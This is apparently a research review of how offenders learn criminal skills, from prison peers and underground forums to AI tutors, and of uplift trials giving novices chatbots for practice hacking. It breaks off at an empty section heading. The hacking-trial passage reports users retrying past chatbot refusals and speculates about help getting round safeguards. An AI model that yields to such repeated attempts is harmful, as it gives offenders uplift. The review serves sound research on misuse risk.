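Johnsen and Khoury looked for new criminal partnerships by comparing pairs of inmates who had served time together in a Norwegian prison with pairs who had just missed each other there. They excluded pairs with a joint charge in the previous five years. Overlapping in prison raised a pair's chance of being charged in the same case within five years by 38%, or about 6 extra cases per 100,000 pairs. The average inmate overlapped with 189 others, so this amounts to roughly one new partnership for every 85 prison stays,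 counting only those the police discovered. Johnsen and Khoury lean towards explaining their results by contacts rather than skill, partly because the inmates who influenced each other's reoffending tended to come from the same municipality.

A cell also seems to be a better place to find a criminal partner than a mentor. The drug effect in France came entirely from cellmates within about five years of the inmate's age, while the Quebec mentors were on average much older than their protégés.

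There is also good evidence for the attitudes explanation, at least for young offenders. In *Breaking Bad*, Stevenson (2017) tested all three explanations in juvenile facilities. Youths who served time alongside aggressive peers from unstable homes committed more crime after release, and their own attitudes and behaviour became more criminal. This held after Stevenson allowed for the peers' criminal experience and gang membership, and in places where the youths were unlikely to meet again. An earlier report version of *Breaking Bad* also covers day schools for delinquent youths, who lived closer together. There, peers with long records or gang connections did influence them, but only if they lived in the same city. So attitudes may spread wherever young offenders are together, while contacts matter when they can keep seeing each other.

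Stevenson's test of skill is weaker because it uses criminal experience as a stand-in. A teenager with ten arrests has plenty of experience but may be a bad thief. The same objection applies to the Norwegian finding that time spent with "top criminals" slightly raises reoffending, since Johnsen and Khoury define them as the 10% of inmates with the most arrests.

Damm and Gorinas make the best case for skill. They reasoned that the effect should appear for every kind of crime if inmates strengthened each other's criminal identity, but only for crimes where know-how and contacts are useful if inmates exchanged those instead. It appeared for drug crimes and for theft, burglary and handling stolen goods, but not for violence. Vandalism and threats fit less well. They take little skill, and Damm and Gorinas include them because they work better in groups, but also say that such crimes often express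 a rejection of society's norms, which supports the criminal identity explanation. Robbery fits even less well. The 2016 version lists it among the crimes that need skill, planning and a network, and finds tentative signs of a reinforcing effect, but the published version reports that the company of other robbers deterred inmates from robbing again. Even the results that fit can't separate skill from contacts, because the test predicts the same pattern for both.

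To measure the skill directly, researchers could give new inmates the simulated burglary that Nee and colleagues used, repeat it just before release, and see whether those who had spent time with burglars improved more than the rest. None of the prison studies discussed here ran such a test.

### What better instructions could change

If the Florida and Danish results reflect learning, then human teaching and existing skill reinforce each other. Someone who has done a few burglaries learns more from burglars' talk than a novice does, and that knowledge helps them learn more from the next conversation. Good teachers, and a chatbot that taught in the same way, would therefore help experienced offenders more than beginners and widen the gap between them.

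But contacts and attitudes explain more of what these studies found than skill does. Where contacts matter most, as they seem to for French drug offenders, better instructions alone would change little, because a man who leaves prison knowing exactly how to sell drugs still needs a supplier. Instructions would also change little where attitudes matter, as among Stevenson's juveniles, who committed more crime without anyone having to teach them how.

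This conclusion applies to brief company that inmates did not choose. The median stay in the Norwegian study was 31 days, and two inmates who overlapped typically did so for about 20 days, much less time than an apprenticeship takes. The type of crime also matters. Drug dealing depends heavily on local suppliers and customers, so a study of drug offenders is likely to find that contacts matter a lot. Know-how could matter more in a fraud that one person can commit from home against strangers in another country.

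## Did online forums and manuals replace mentors before chatbots?

Criminal instructions were plentiful long before chatbots. From the 1990s onwards, people posted guides, programs and advice on underground forums, where beginners could get them without knowing any criminals. If beginners had relied on mentors mainly for information, the forums should have reduced their need for mentors.

The comparison is rough, because nobody counted criminal mentors before and after the internet spread. The internet also gave beginners both more to read and far more people to ask. If beginners kept learning from people, the reason may be that written instructions were inadequate or that teachers had become easier to find.

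### Asking strangers

In *Crime from the keyboard*, Hutchings (2014) studied how hackers and computer fraudsters start and how they learn from each other. She read court documents from 54 cases and interviewed 15 Australian police officers and seven hackers, two of whom also committed fraud. Five of the hackers were still offending.

One of the hackers, aged 27, had learned in online chat rooms. He told Hutchings that he had since taught between 25 and 40 other people to hack. Another, aged 18, had got to know people on a seedy image board and learned from what they told him, but he hacked alone. If the police had caught him, their records would have shown a solo offender, although he had had several teachers. Eleven of Hutchings's 54 court cases involved at least three people offending together, but this doesn't show who had taught the offenders in the other 43.

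One police officer contrasted this with older kinds of crime, saying that a would-be armed robber can't go up to people in the street and ask "excuse me mate, you done any stickups before", but a would-be fraudster could ask a whole chat room the equivalent. The officer thought that people who kept asking questions were soon giving advice themselves.

The internet made human teachers easier for these offenders to find, and it let one teacher reach dozens of pupils. Still, all three of the interviewed hackers who worked in groups had met some of their accomplices in person. One of them belonged to a group of four or five students who stole passwords at their university.

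Seven volunteers cannot show how common any of this was. Hutchings also recruited them through acquaintances in the computer industry, who passed on her invitation. This method favours sociable offenders, because someone who had learned alone from manuals and never discussed it would have been unlikely to receive the invitation.

Some evidence suggests that the people hackers see every day matter less to their offending than is the case for other offenders. *Do cyber birds flock together?* (2019) compared people who had committed cyber-dependent crimes, which are impossible without a computer, with traditional offenders. Cyber offenders resembled their social contacts less in whether they broke the law than traditional offenders did. In both groups, the similarity was stronger for contacts of the same age and sex, and for those the offender saw daily. The weaker similarity among cyber offenders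 could mean that hackers learn from people online instead of from their friends, or that they learn from nobody.

### Lessons in a forum archive

Forum archives preserve some of the teaching. *Configuring Zeus* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2017) examined 65 public posts about Zeus, a program that criminals used to steal online banking passwords. The posts came from nine forums and dated from 2008 to 2012. Users had to set Zeus up for each bank they wanted to target, which took skill and experience.

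Hutchings and Clayton found detailed explanations of the set-up only in replies to questions. A learner who was stuck could describe the problem and ask what to do, which the British laser builders could not do with a journal article. One beginner posted his settings and asked someone to check them. The studies of mentors and accomplices offered no direct evidence that learners were corrected, but this beginner was plainly looking for correction.

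One forum member got no reply to his question. A day later he thanked the forum sarcastically, posted the answer he had worked out himself and asked anyone who disagreed to tell him. Another member complained that someone he had helped had not given him the promised share. Some people apparently deleted their posts once they had an answer, so later readers could not learn from the exchange. A stranger who supplied a free copy of a program might also have hidden in it a way to take over what the user stole, a risk that a mentor might have warned a beginner about.

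In 2011 somebody leaked the source code for Zeus, which made a version of the program free to anyone. One forum member who had the complete code wrote that he had tried and failed to get it working, and suggested that others work on it with him.

These posts come from forums that police had seized or closed, or whose contents had leaked. Hutchings and Clayton saw only public messages, and private conversations may have contained better teaching. Experienced offenders had little reason to post beginners' questions, and the posts cannot show how many people read the answers and succeeded without ever posting.

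Written guides and human help also complemented each other. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) summarises Richet's 2013 argument that hacking spread among young people partly because online communities offered peer support along with tutorials and toolkits. A beginner who couldn't follow a guide could ask other members for help.

### What a manual leaves out

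In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), an article about Islamist terrorists and online manuals, the political scientist Michael Kenney used two Greek words for the knowledge terrorists need. *Techne* is technical knowledge that can be written down as general instructions. *Mētis* is practical cunning, which people develop by doing something repeatedly in real conditions. It includes noticing surveillance, improvising when a plan goes wrong and behaving unremarkably in a particular neighbourhood. Kenney argued that militants can learn techne from online manuals, but to develop mētis they need practice, ideally alongside experienced people.

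Mētis overlaps with tacit knowledge but puts more weight on adapting to circumstances, including an opponent who is also adapting. Written instructions go out of date when the police or a bank's security staff change what they do. Readers can't learn of the change from an old manual, but someone still active in the trade could probably tell them.

Kenney's evidence came from case studies and interviews. In a second article, *"Dumb" Yet Deadly* (2010), he found that militants in Britain and Spain often made elementary mistakes in tradecraft, the skill of operating undetected. This fits his argument, but researchers know most about plots that the police discovered, and careless plotters are easier to discover. The cases also don't isolate the effect of manuals, because militants who trained in person differed from the rest in other ways, including their contacts and commitment. Nor did poor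 tradecraft make the militants harmless, as the article's title indicates. Someone planning only one attack may need much less cunning than a thief who hopes to make a living from theft for twenty years.

### How phishing groups found their members

Groups that steal from online bank accounts can look online for accomplices as easily as for victims. Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol (2017), in *Cybercriminal networks, social ties and online forums*, analysed 18 Dutch police investigations of groups that used malicious software or phishing (posing as someone trusted to trick people into revealing their passwords). Some groups had grown entirely through people the members knew, and others entirely through forums. Other groups used both: some began among acquaintances and found specialists on forums, while others began on forums and recruited local criminals through acquaintances. Most of the groups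 still found their accomplices mainly through people they knew.

In a companion study, Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol (2016), in *Origin, growth and criminal capabilities of cybercriminal networks*, interviewed investigators and prosecutors about 22 groups in Britain, the United States and Germany. They learned how 21 of the groups had formed:

| How the group formed | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Entirely through people the members knew | 8 |
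| Through people the members knew, with specialists from forums | 8 |
| Mainly through forums | 5 |

In the 16 groups that began among acquaintances, the central members had typically grown up in the same community, committed other crimes together or been in the same prison. Some had met at university. Members appeared to prefer working with people they already knew, according to *Cybercriminal networks*, a summary by the Dutch research institute NSCR of Leukfeldt's work on all forty groups.

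Eighteen of the 22 groups still used forums in some way, and the four that never did had all grown entirely through acquaintances. The other four groups in the table's top row must therefore have bought or sold things on forums, although they recruited nobody there. Together with the eight groups that found specialists on forums, they make 12 out of 21 that combined old acquaintances with online help. In one London group, two of the three central members had met as university students. They bought their malicious software on a forum but turned to their own community to recruit bank employees and people to move the money.

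The five groups that formed mainly through forums show that offline acquaintances were not essential. Two members of one group had met in an online chat about programming and known each other for a long time but, according to the investigator, had never met in person. Leukfeldt and his colleagues also found that forums helped a few people, or even one person, to operate internationally without first building contacts abroad. But in several of these online partnerships, the forum had replaced the neighbourhood or the prison only as a place to meet, and the members still had relationships that had lasted for years.

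Most members of these networks didn't need to become hackers. In the Dutch investigations, one person with technical expertise was enough, and the people in charge were largely career criminals without exceptional technical knowledge. In a later study, Leukfeldt, Kleemans and colleagues likewise describe a mixture of old-school criminals and a few technically skilled members. Because the career criminals had someone to do the technical work, they didn't need that person to teach them.

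The forums tried to help criminals find strangers they could trust enough to work with. *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, 2020) describes closed forums where applicants had to prove that they were active criminals, for instance by handing over stolen card details or writing a tutorial. Buyers also rated sellers. These checks were imperfect, and one supposedly exclusive forum eventually admitted many people without the required skills. Members also had to worry that the administrators would disappear with their money or that the police were running the site, as Dutch police did with the Hansa market in 2017. Leukfeldt and colleagues leave open how far forums have solved the problem of trust.

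The cases counted in the table are not a representative sample of cybercrime. The researchers found the international cases through contacts in specialist police units, who may have steered them towards spectacular ones. Groups that escaped investigation do not appear. A study of groups also largely excludes people who learned from a manual and then worked alone, who would be the best evidence that manuals had replaced human contact.

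### From learning a tool to renting the result

While some beginners were learning from forums, other people were making that learning unnecessary. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* likens newcomers to the hacking underground in the 1990s to apprentices. They started with tools that others had built and that they barely understood, and developed their skills over time. Hackers admired technical mastery, so newcomers had a reason besides money to keep learning.

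Toolmakers could reach more customers by selling to people who would never become skilled. But the tools were hard to use, and buyers needed help to set them up and keep them working, so a second market developed in customer assistance. As the tools improved and became more standardised, their makers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the labour of running it together as a service, which became cybercrime-as-a-service.

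Zeus went through the same change. Shortly after the source code leaked, a forum member advertised the program already installed and ready to use for $250, plus $50 a month after the first month. The code was now free, so customers were paying mostly for the installation, which the man looking for partners had been unable to do.

For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2021) interviewed eleven people who helped run "booter" services, which knock websites or internet connections offline for a fee. They also read discussions on forums and chat channels. Customers of these services need no technical skill because they delegate the attack to a human seller.

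Many of the people selling the attacks did not learn much either. They spent most of their time keeping servers running, dealing with complaints and replacing accounts that legitimate companies had closed. One former provider complained that you "learn nothing new" in the job. Small services often resold the capacity of larger ones, and one provider said 70% of his capacity came from other sites. The industry could therefore serve many customers while only a few people had the skill to build anything.

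Yet a modest form of apprenticeship survived among the people who maintained these services. Collier and colleagues found that they passed each other rules of thumb for keeping the services online and avoiding the police, often without knowing why a particular trick worked. Much of this knowledge resembles Kenney's mētis, since it consisted of practical responses to opponents who kept changing their methods. Customers did not have to learn how to run a service, but they still had to judge whom to trust. One complained in a chat channel that a provider had delivered half of what he paid for, blocked him and suspended his server.

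### Did offenders need people less?

Services did reduce the demand for teachers where a seller could provide the whole crime, as with attacks on websites. The customer still needs a seller, but a brief purchase from a stranger creates a far weaker tie than an apprenticeship. An AI agent could in principle replace the human seller as well.

For bank fraud, the internet seems to have supplemented personal contacts more than it replaced them. Career criminals who already knew people willing to move stolen money could buy the software they lacked online. The same software would probably have been less useful to someone without those contacts. But that person could also look for them on a forum, as some groups that formed online seem to have done. Forums probably reduced criminals' reliance on particular friends or neighbours more than their need for other people.

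The evidence is weakest on offenders who taught themselves. Criminologists have found their subjects through police files, forum posts and personal introductions, which would all miss someone who read a guide without commenting, committed a fraud alone and got away with it. A better study would ask a broad sample of offenders how they learned a crime that existed before and after the internet, such as cheque fraud, and compare people who started in different decades.

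Such a study would also have to look beyond hacking. A beginner in cybercrime can read the instructions, try them and ask about the result at the same computer, but a forum member can't see what a beginner in burglary overlooks at a house. The research on forums therefore cannot show whether online guides changed how people learn burglary or face-to-face confidence tricks.

Although human teachers survived the arrival of forums, beginners might turn to people for know-how much less if a chatbot answered every question promptly. Forum members answered late or not at all, sometimes wanted payment, and could be rude to people who asked foolish questions. Such a chatbot would remove those obstacles. But besides know-how, the London group needed employees inside banks, and it found them through its own community.

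## What does lawful training show about learning a craft from AI?

Researchers cannot assign beginners to learn crime from a mentor or a chatbot, but they can run the equivalent experiment in lawful work. They can give some surgical trainees an AI tutor and others a human one, record what both groups do, and test them afterwards. Some lawful skills resemble criminal ones. A customer-service agent has to win over a stranger in a text chat, and a programmer has to get unfamiliar software working, as the forum members struggling with Zeus did.

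Lawful and criminal learners differ mainly in the feedback they get. A surgical simulator measures every movement, and a faulty program usually produces an error message. A swindler whose target walks away may never find out why, and a burglar who makes a serious mistake may be jailed for several years before he can try again. Employers and researchers also choose AI tools suited to the task, while an offender may have only a general chatbot that refuses to answer. Because these differences mostly favour the lawful learner, AI that teaches a lawful skill badly will probably teach the criminal counterpart no better, but success in a surgical simulator is only weak evidence that AI can teach burglary.

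### Learning from records of experts at work

An AI system might learn a skill from examples of experts' work, even when the experts cannot explain what they do. Cho and colleagues tested this on maths tutoring. They collected 320 short exchanges in which a primary-school child had made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert teacher. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, used these to write out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

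They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups, which came to 456 people after exclusions. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies. Four of the groups also received a guide, and each person then wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake:

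| Guide the beginners received | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the AI without seeing the exchanges | 0.48 |
| Written by the AI from the exchanges, but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Drawn up from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the AI from the exchanges, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Beginners with the last guide scored about as well as the experts and significantly better than every other group. But most of their advantage over beginners who had the experts' own account came from tone. They closed 0.82 points more of the gap in caring, while the difference in usefulness could have been chance. The AI's guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort first, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try".

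The experts' replies were full of encouragement, but the guide from the interviews mentioned it only as one option among many. Telling a tutor to be encouraging is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, even if it may sound too obvious to count as expertise. Such knowledge stays unwritten because nobody realises the learner needs telling. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that the AI conveyed the harder part of the job, which is getting a child to see the mistake.

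The scoring adds to that doubt. Experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed well with the model's on caring (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). No one checked whether children learned more from the better replies.

The method also needs plenty of examples and a capable model. When the AI wrote the replies itself, a guide based on one to three exchanges gave inconsistent results, and a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from the guides it wrote. The obvious limit for crime is that the method needs a record the model can read. Fraud by text message leaves one, at least in principle, but the older swindler's evening in the hotel bar does not.

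In an earlier and larger study, *Generative AI at Work* (first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer service agents during chats. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to a summary in *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of AI in product management. On average, agents resolved 15% more problems. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and the best gained little. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the highly skilled ones.

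One would expect that pattern if the assistant was passing on what good agents already knew. Similarly, an apprentice learns nothing new from a chatbot if a mentor has already taught the same lesson. But experienced agents did not necessarily have a teacher, so the result does not show that agents with a helpful senior colleague gained less.

A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had more mixed results. AI help shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers detected no fall in the number of customers who had to try again. There were also signs that it disrupted the best agents' work. As in the tutoring experiment, the clearest improvement was in how the help came across.

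Beginners do not always gain most, either. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a 2024 study in which small-business owners in Kenya received advice from GPT-4. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while those doing badly did worse. A support agent receives a suggested reply to a specific message, but the owner of a struggling shop has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits the shop. A self-employed thief's position is closer to the shop owner's.

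### An AI tutor against a human one

Surgery depends much more on somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have tested AI tutors on a simulator in which medical students remove a virtual brain tumour, using two instruments whose handles imitate the feel of tissue. The tutors, which are not chatbots, receive the instruments' movements directly from the simulator, so students don't have to notice or describe their mistakes. This removes the problem Collins called mismatched salience, which remains when a chatbot works from typed questions.

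In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) report the first of these trials to compare an AI tutor with human teachers. They randomly divided 70 students into three groups. Between practice operations, 23 students received feedback from the AI tutor on bleeding, force and how they moved the instruments. Another 24 received it from one of two senior trainee neurosurgeons, who watched remotely, and 23 received none. A separate AI system scored every operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

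By the last practice operation, the AI-taught students' scores had risen from −0.57 to 0.14. Scores barely changed for the students taught by two experienced surgeons (−0.60 to −0.62) or for those given no feedback (−0.53 to −0.56). Taken at face value, these results would mean that the students learned nothing from the surgeons.

Human experts disagreed with the machine's score. They watched recordings of a final, more realistic operation without knowing who had taught whom, and rated the AI-taught students 4.63 out of 7, the human-taught students 4.40 and the untaught students 3.86, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The two assessments disagreed partly because each favoured a different teacher. The AI tutor had covered four of the 16 measurements behind the machine's score, while the instructors had covered all six categories in the human ratings. The AI tutor's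 students also improved on eight measurements it had not covered, so it was not merely coaching them for its own test. But the instructors were at a disadvantage too, because the pandemic kept them out of the room and they had to choose their feedback from a prepared list.

Later trials compared AI with human teachers more fairly. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to August 2025, including a 2024 trial by Yilmaz and colleagues with instructors in the room. It describes the AI feedback in that trial as comparable to the instructors'. Without the 2022 trial, the review's average difference in machine scores between AI-taught and human-taught students was zero.

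They also report a small advantage for AI in human ratings, of 0.20 points, but it is no longer significant if any one of the three studies behind it is left out. About 80% of the weight comes from a Taiwanese study with serious flaws in its randomisation. That study added a course taught by experts with AI help to the usual training, so the advantage is better evidence about using AI alongside a teacher than about replacing one.

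Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tested that combination directly. Their AI system detected errors during the operation for all 87 students, who differed only in how they were told about the errors. The AI system spoke to 30 students itself. A trainee neurosurgeon in the room repeated the system's exact words to another 29. The other 28 had a trainee neurosurgeon who saw the same alerts but could rephrase the advice and adapt it to the student.

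Students who received tailored advice did best. On a realistic operation without feedback, they averaged −0.14, compared with −0.32 for students who had heard the AI's words from a person and −0.35 for students who had heard them from the machine. They also caused less risk of bleeding and injury than the machine-taught group. In one practice operation, students did better when a person repeated the AI's words than when the machine spoke them, which suggests that a teacher's presence can help by itself.

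The size of the benefit is less certain. In the last practice operation, which also had no feedback, overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups. One person taught the whole tailored group, so it is unclear how much of the group's result came from the method and how much from his talent as a teacher. All three groups still scored on the novice side of zero, and each student had only one 90-minute session.

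Giglio and colleagues had no group with a human teacher and no AI, so they could not show that AI improved on ordinary teaching. Deciding whether AI complements a teacher takes four groups. Let *N* be the average score of students with neither kind of teaching, *A* with AI only, *H* with a human only and *B* with both. AI is a complement if it adds more for students who already have a teacher:

*B* − *H* > *A* − *N*

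This rearranges to *B* − *A* > *H* − *N*, so the test is whether adding a human teacher helps students more when they have AI than when they have no other teaching. In Giglio and colleagues' realistic operation, *B* − *A* was 0.20. In the 2022 trial, AI-taught students scored 0.53 higher than the human-taught group on the same scale and 0.49 higher than the untaught group, so *H* − *N* was −0.04. Since 0.20 is greater than −0.04, AI and human teaching are complements on those figures.

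But this calculation uses numbers from trials with different AI tutors, and in one of them the teachers worked remotely from a script. A good teacher in the room might well raise an untaught student's score by more than 0.20, in which case the same calculation would class AI as a substitute. Of the 23 students the AI taught in 2022, 22 said they would rather learn from both AI and a teacher.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

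Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. Performance is what someone can do at the time, with whatever help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what the person can do, and it shows only later or without the help. Someone who follows a satnav across a city performs well but may learn none of the streets. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which cites a 2015 paper by Soderstrom and Bjork for this distinction, reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI raises performance but does not improve, and sometimes reduces, what people can do without it.

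The best-known early example comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam that they sat without AI. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped prepare instead of simply supplying answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam, but its users still did no better there than students who had never had AI.

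Shen and Tamkin ran a similar test on adults. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that saw their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, but everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

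The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think that is how they learned. They also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
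| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. People also chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The seven who did so scored about the same as programmers without AI. Careful use may therefore prevent the loss of learning, but there is little sign here that it teaches more than working without AI.

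An offender might learn more than these participants did. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same amount, so they had little reason to master a library they might never use again. Someone who hopes to make a living from a skill has more reason to ask follow-up questions. More than half of the participants had also been programming for at least seven years, so they were more like experienced hackers trying a new tool than beginners. And the experiment compared AI with working alone, so a colleague who wrote the code on request might have hurt their learning just as much.

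Some workers keep what they learn from AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that when a customer-service assistant broke down, agents who had used it remained more productive than they had been before it arrived, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. These agents had seen suggestions in real conversations over weeks or months, and still had to decide what to send. In contrast, Shen and Tamkin describe a study of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The study compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants' extra ability disappeared when they lost access. The consultants had used AI to do work that was beyond them, whereas the support agents were getting better at a job they already had.

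Longer-term evidence is thin. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people acquire elite skills, finds that practice styles differ between cohorts of users in a way consistent with AI-assisted practice. Neither differences in skill nor established users taking up AI explains the shift. But the study infers AI use from patterns of practice, so it does not show that AI caused the change. For the effect on later unaided performance, it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Practising with AI for years may slow the growth of skill, but this has not been established.

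The distinction affects what investigators can conclude from an offender's chat history. If a fraudster wrote a hundred convincing messages with AI help, the record would show his performance with the chatbot but not whether he could write the next message without it. He may not care about that as long as the chatbot keeps working.

### Do learners stop asking people?

Programmers used to ask many of their questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where strangers answer them. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen found that visits and new questions fell after ChatGPT's release, particularly on topics ChatGPT handled well. Most of those who left were newer users. Activity in comparable communities on Reddit, a discussion site, did not decline, and the researchers suggest that social ties there kept people coming.

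This is direct evidence of substitution in the second sense, in which learners stop seeking human teachers. But it applies to brief answers from strangers, the weakest form of apprenticeship. An underground forum shares some features with both sites, since beginners post technical questions there and regular members trade and talk. If the pattern carried over, the beginners' questions would disappear first and the trading would continue.

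More recent evidence comes from Google Summer of Code, a programme with real mentors. It pairs newcomers with volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and pays the newcomers for their work. Some newcomers later become mentors themselves. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read the mentors' private mailing list up to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators that summer.

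AI made some of the mentors' work easier, such as introducing newcomers to a project and tracking their progress. But it made it harder to tell what a newcomer understood. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the applicant could not use basic programming tools. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. One newcomer said they would send no more work until an AI usage limit reset. Mentors spent more of their time checking work and enforcing rules, and less of it teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

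The learners in this programme had kept their mentors, but some had stopped doing the part of the work that mentors used to teach from, and the mentors were becoming less willing to continue. AI can therefore weaken an apprenticeship by reducing mentors' willingness to teach. Asking only whether learners still seek mentors would not reveal this.

Some mentors responded by relying more on personal acquaintance. They favoured applicants with a long record in the project, or watched them write code over a shared screen. Criminals who recruit online could face the same difficulty. The closed forums that asked applicants to write a tutorial treated it as proof of skill, but a chatbot can now write one for someone without the skill.

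Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, so their account of what newcomers learned is second-hand. People with complaints may also have been more likely to write to the mailing list. Summer of Code pays newcomers, which gives them a reason to impress a mentor whether or not they want to learn. By contrast, a burglar's apprentice who only pretends to understand will probably be found out on the first job.

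### Which kinds of tacit knowledge has AI conveyed?

The best evidence is that people can learn relational knowledge from AI. AI drew some of this knowledge from tutors' replies and passed it to beginners within a single session. The support agents' lasting gains suggest that people can retain it, at least when they keep using it in real conversations.

AI tutors have also taught some physical skills, but with equipment that few criminals would have. The surgical tutors worked because a simulator tracked the students' hand movements several times a second. A pickpocket who asks a chatbot for advice has no simulator, and would have to describe a movement he may not know he is making.

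The evidence on collective knowledge is limited to style. Less skilled support agents came to write more like their best colleagues, and an offender might learn to sound like an insider in the same way. Sounding right in a text chat is a small part of belonging to a trade, but it could be enough for a fraud carried out entirely by message. None of these studies tested whether experienced people accepted newcomers taught by AI, and the Summer of Code mentors had begun to trust polished work less.

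## What happened in trials that gave beginners a chatbot?

Trainee tutors, surgeons and programmers are only stand-ins for beginners in crime, but some researchers have run uplift studies on work closer to what governments worry about. They gave beginners a chatbot and asked them to break into practice computers, or to do harmless laboratory work that requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. None of these studies covers burglary or fraud. The participants were volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, so the studies measure what beginners can do with AI but not whether they would choose to do it.

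### Breaking into practice computers

The British government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three exercises. Each exercise was a chain of questions that led through a complete attack on a practice system. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used these models as chatbots and had eight hours, according to a follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

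Most of AI's estimated effects on finishing an exercise were statistically insignificant. Almost nobody finished the two harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. A larger benefit for novices is plausible, since less skilled customer-service agents also gained the most from their AI assistant, but Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for it as limited. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy exercise.

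Among people who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences could be chance too. They are also hard to interpret, because the people who finished with AI may not be comparable to those who finished without it. If AI helped some slower novices finish, their times would make it look less useful than it was.

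Novices gained most on the first questions in each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, in which AI makes people better at every step.

Suppose 100 novices attempt an exercise with four questions. Without AI, 40 of them answer the first question, and 80% of those who reach each later question answer it, so about 20 finish. If AI gets 70 novices past the first question and changes nothing else, about 36 finish. But if only one in 50 of those who reach the last question can answer it, on average fewer than one of the 100 finishes, with or without AI. Onboarding uplift could therefore produce a clear gain on an easy exercise and almost none on a hard one, roughly the pattern RAND found.

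A mentor also helps a beginner get started by showing them where to begin and that the job can be done. The trial cannot separate the skills that novices gained from AI from the motivation it gave them, so some of their improvement may have come from encouragement rather than instruction.

Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more further attempts. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots whose safeguards worked some of the time. People might have gained more from a model without safeguards, or from having an acquaintance who already knew how to get round them. If such an acquaintance does help, a chatbot would be more useful to someone with criminal contacts than to someone without.

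A larger contest showed a bigger difference, but it is weak evidence about beginners. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares teams in an online hacking competition the company held in November 2025. Of the 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, 73.3% solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the 958 teams without AI. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with. The results are also for teams rather than beginners working alone, and Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells cybersecurity training.

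### Eight weeks in a laboratory

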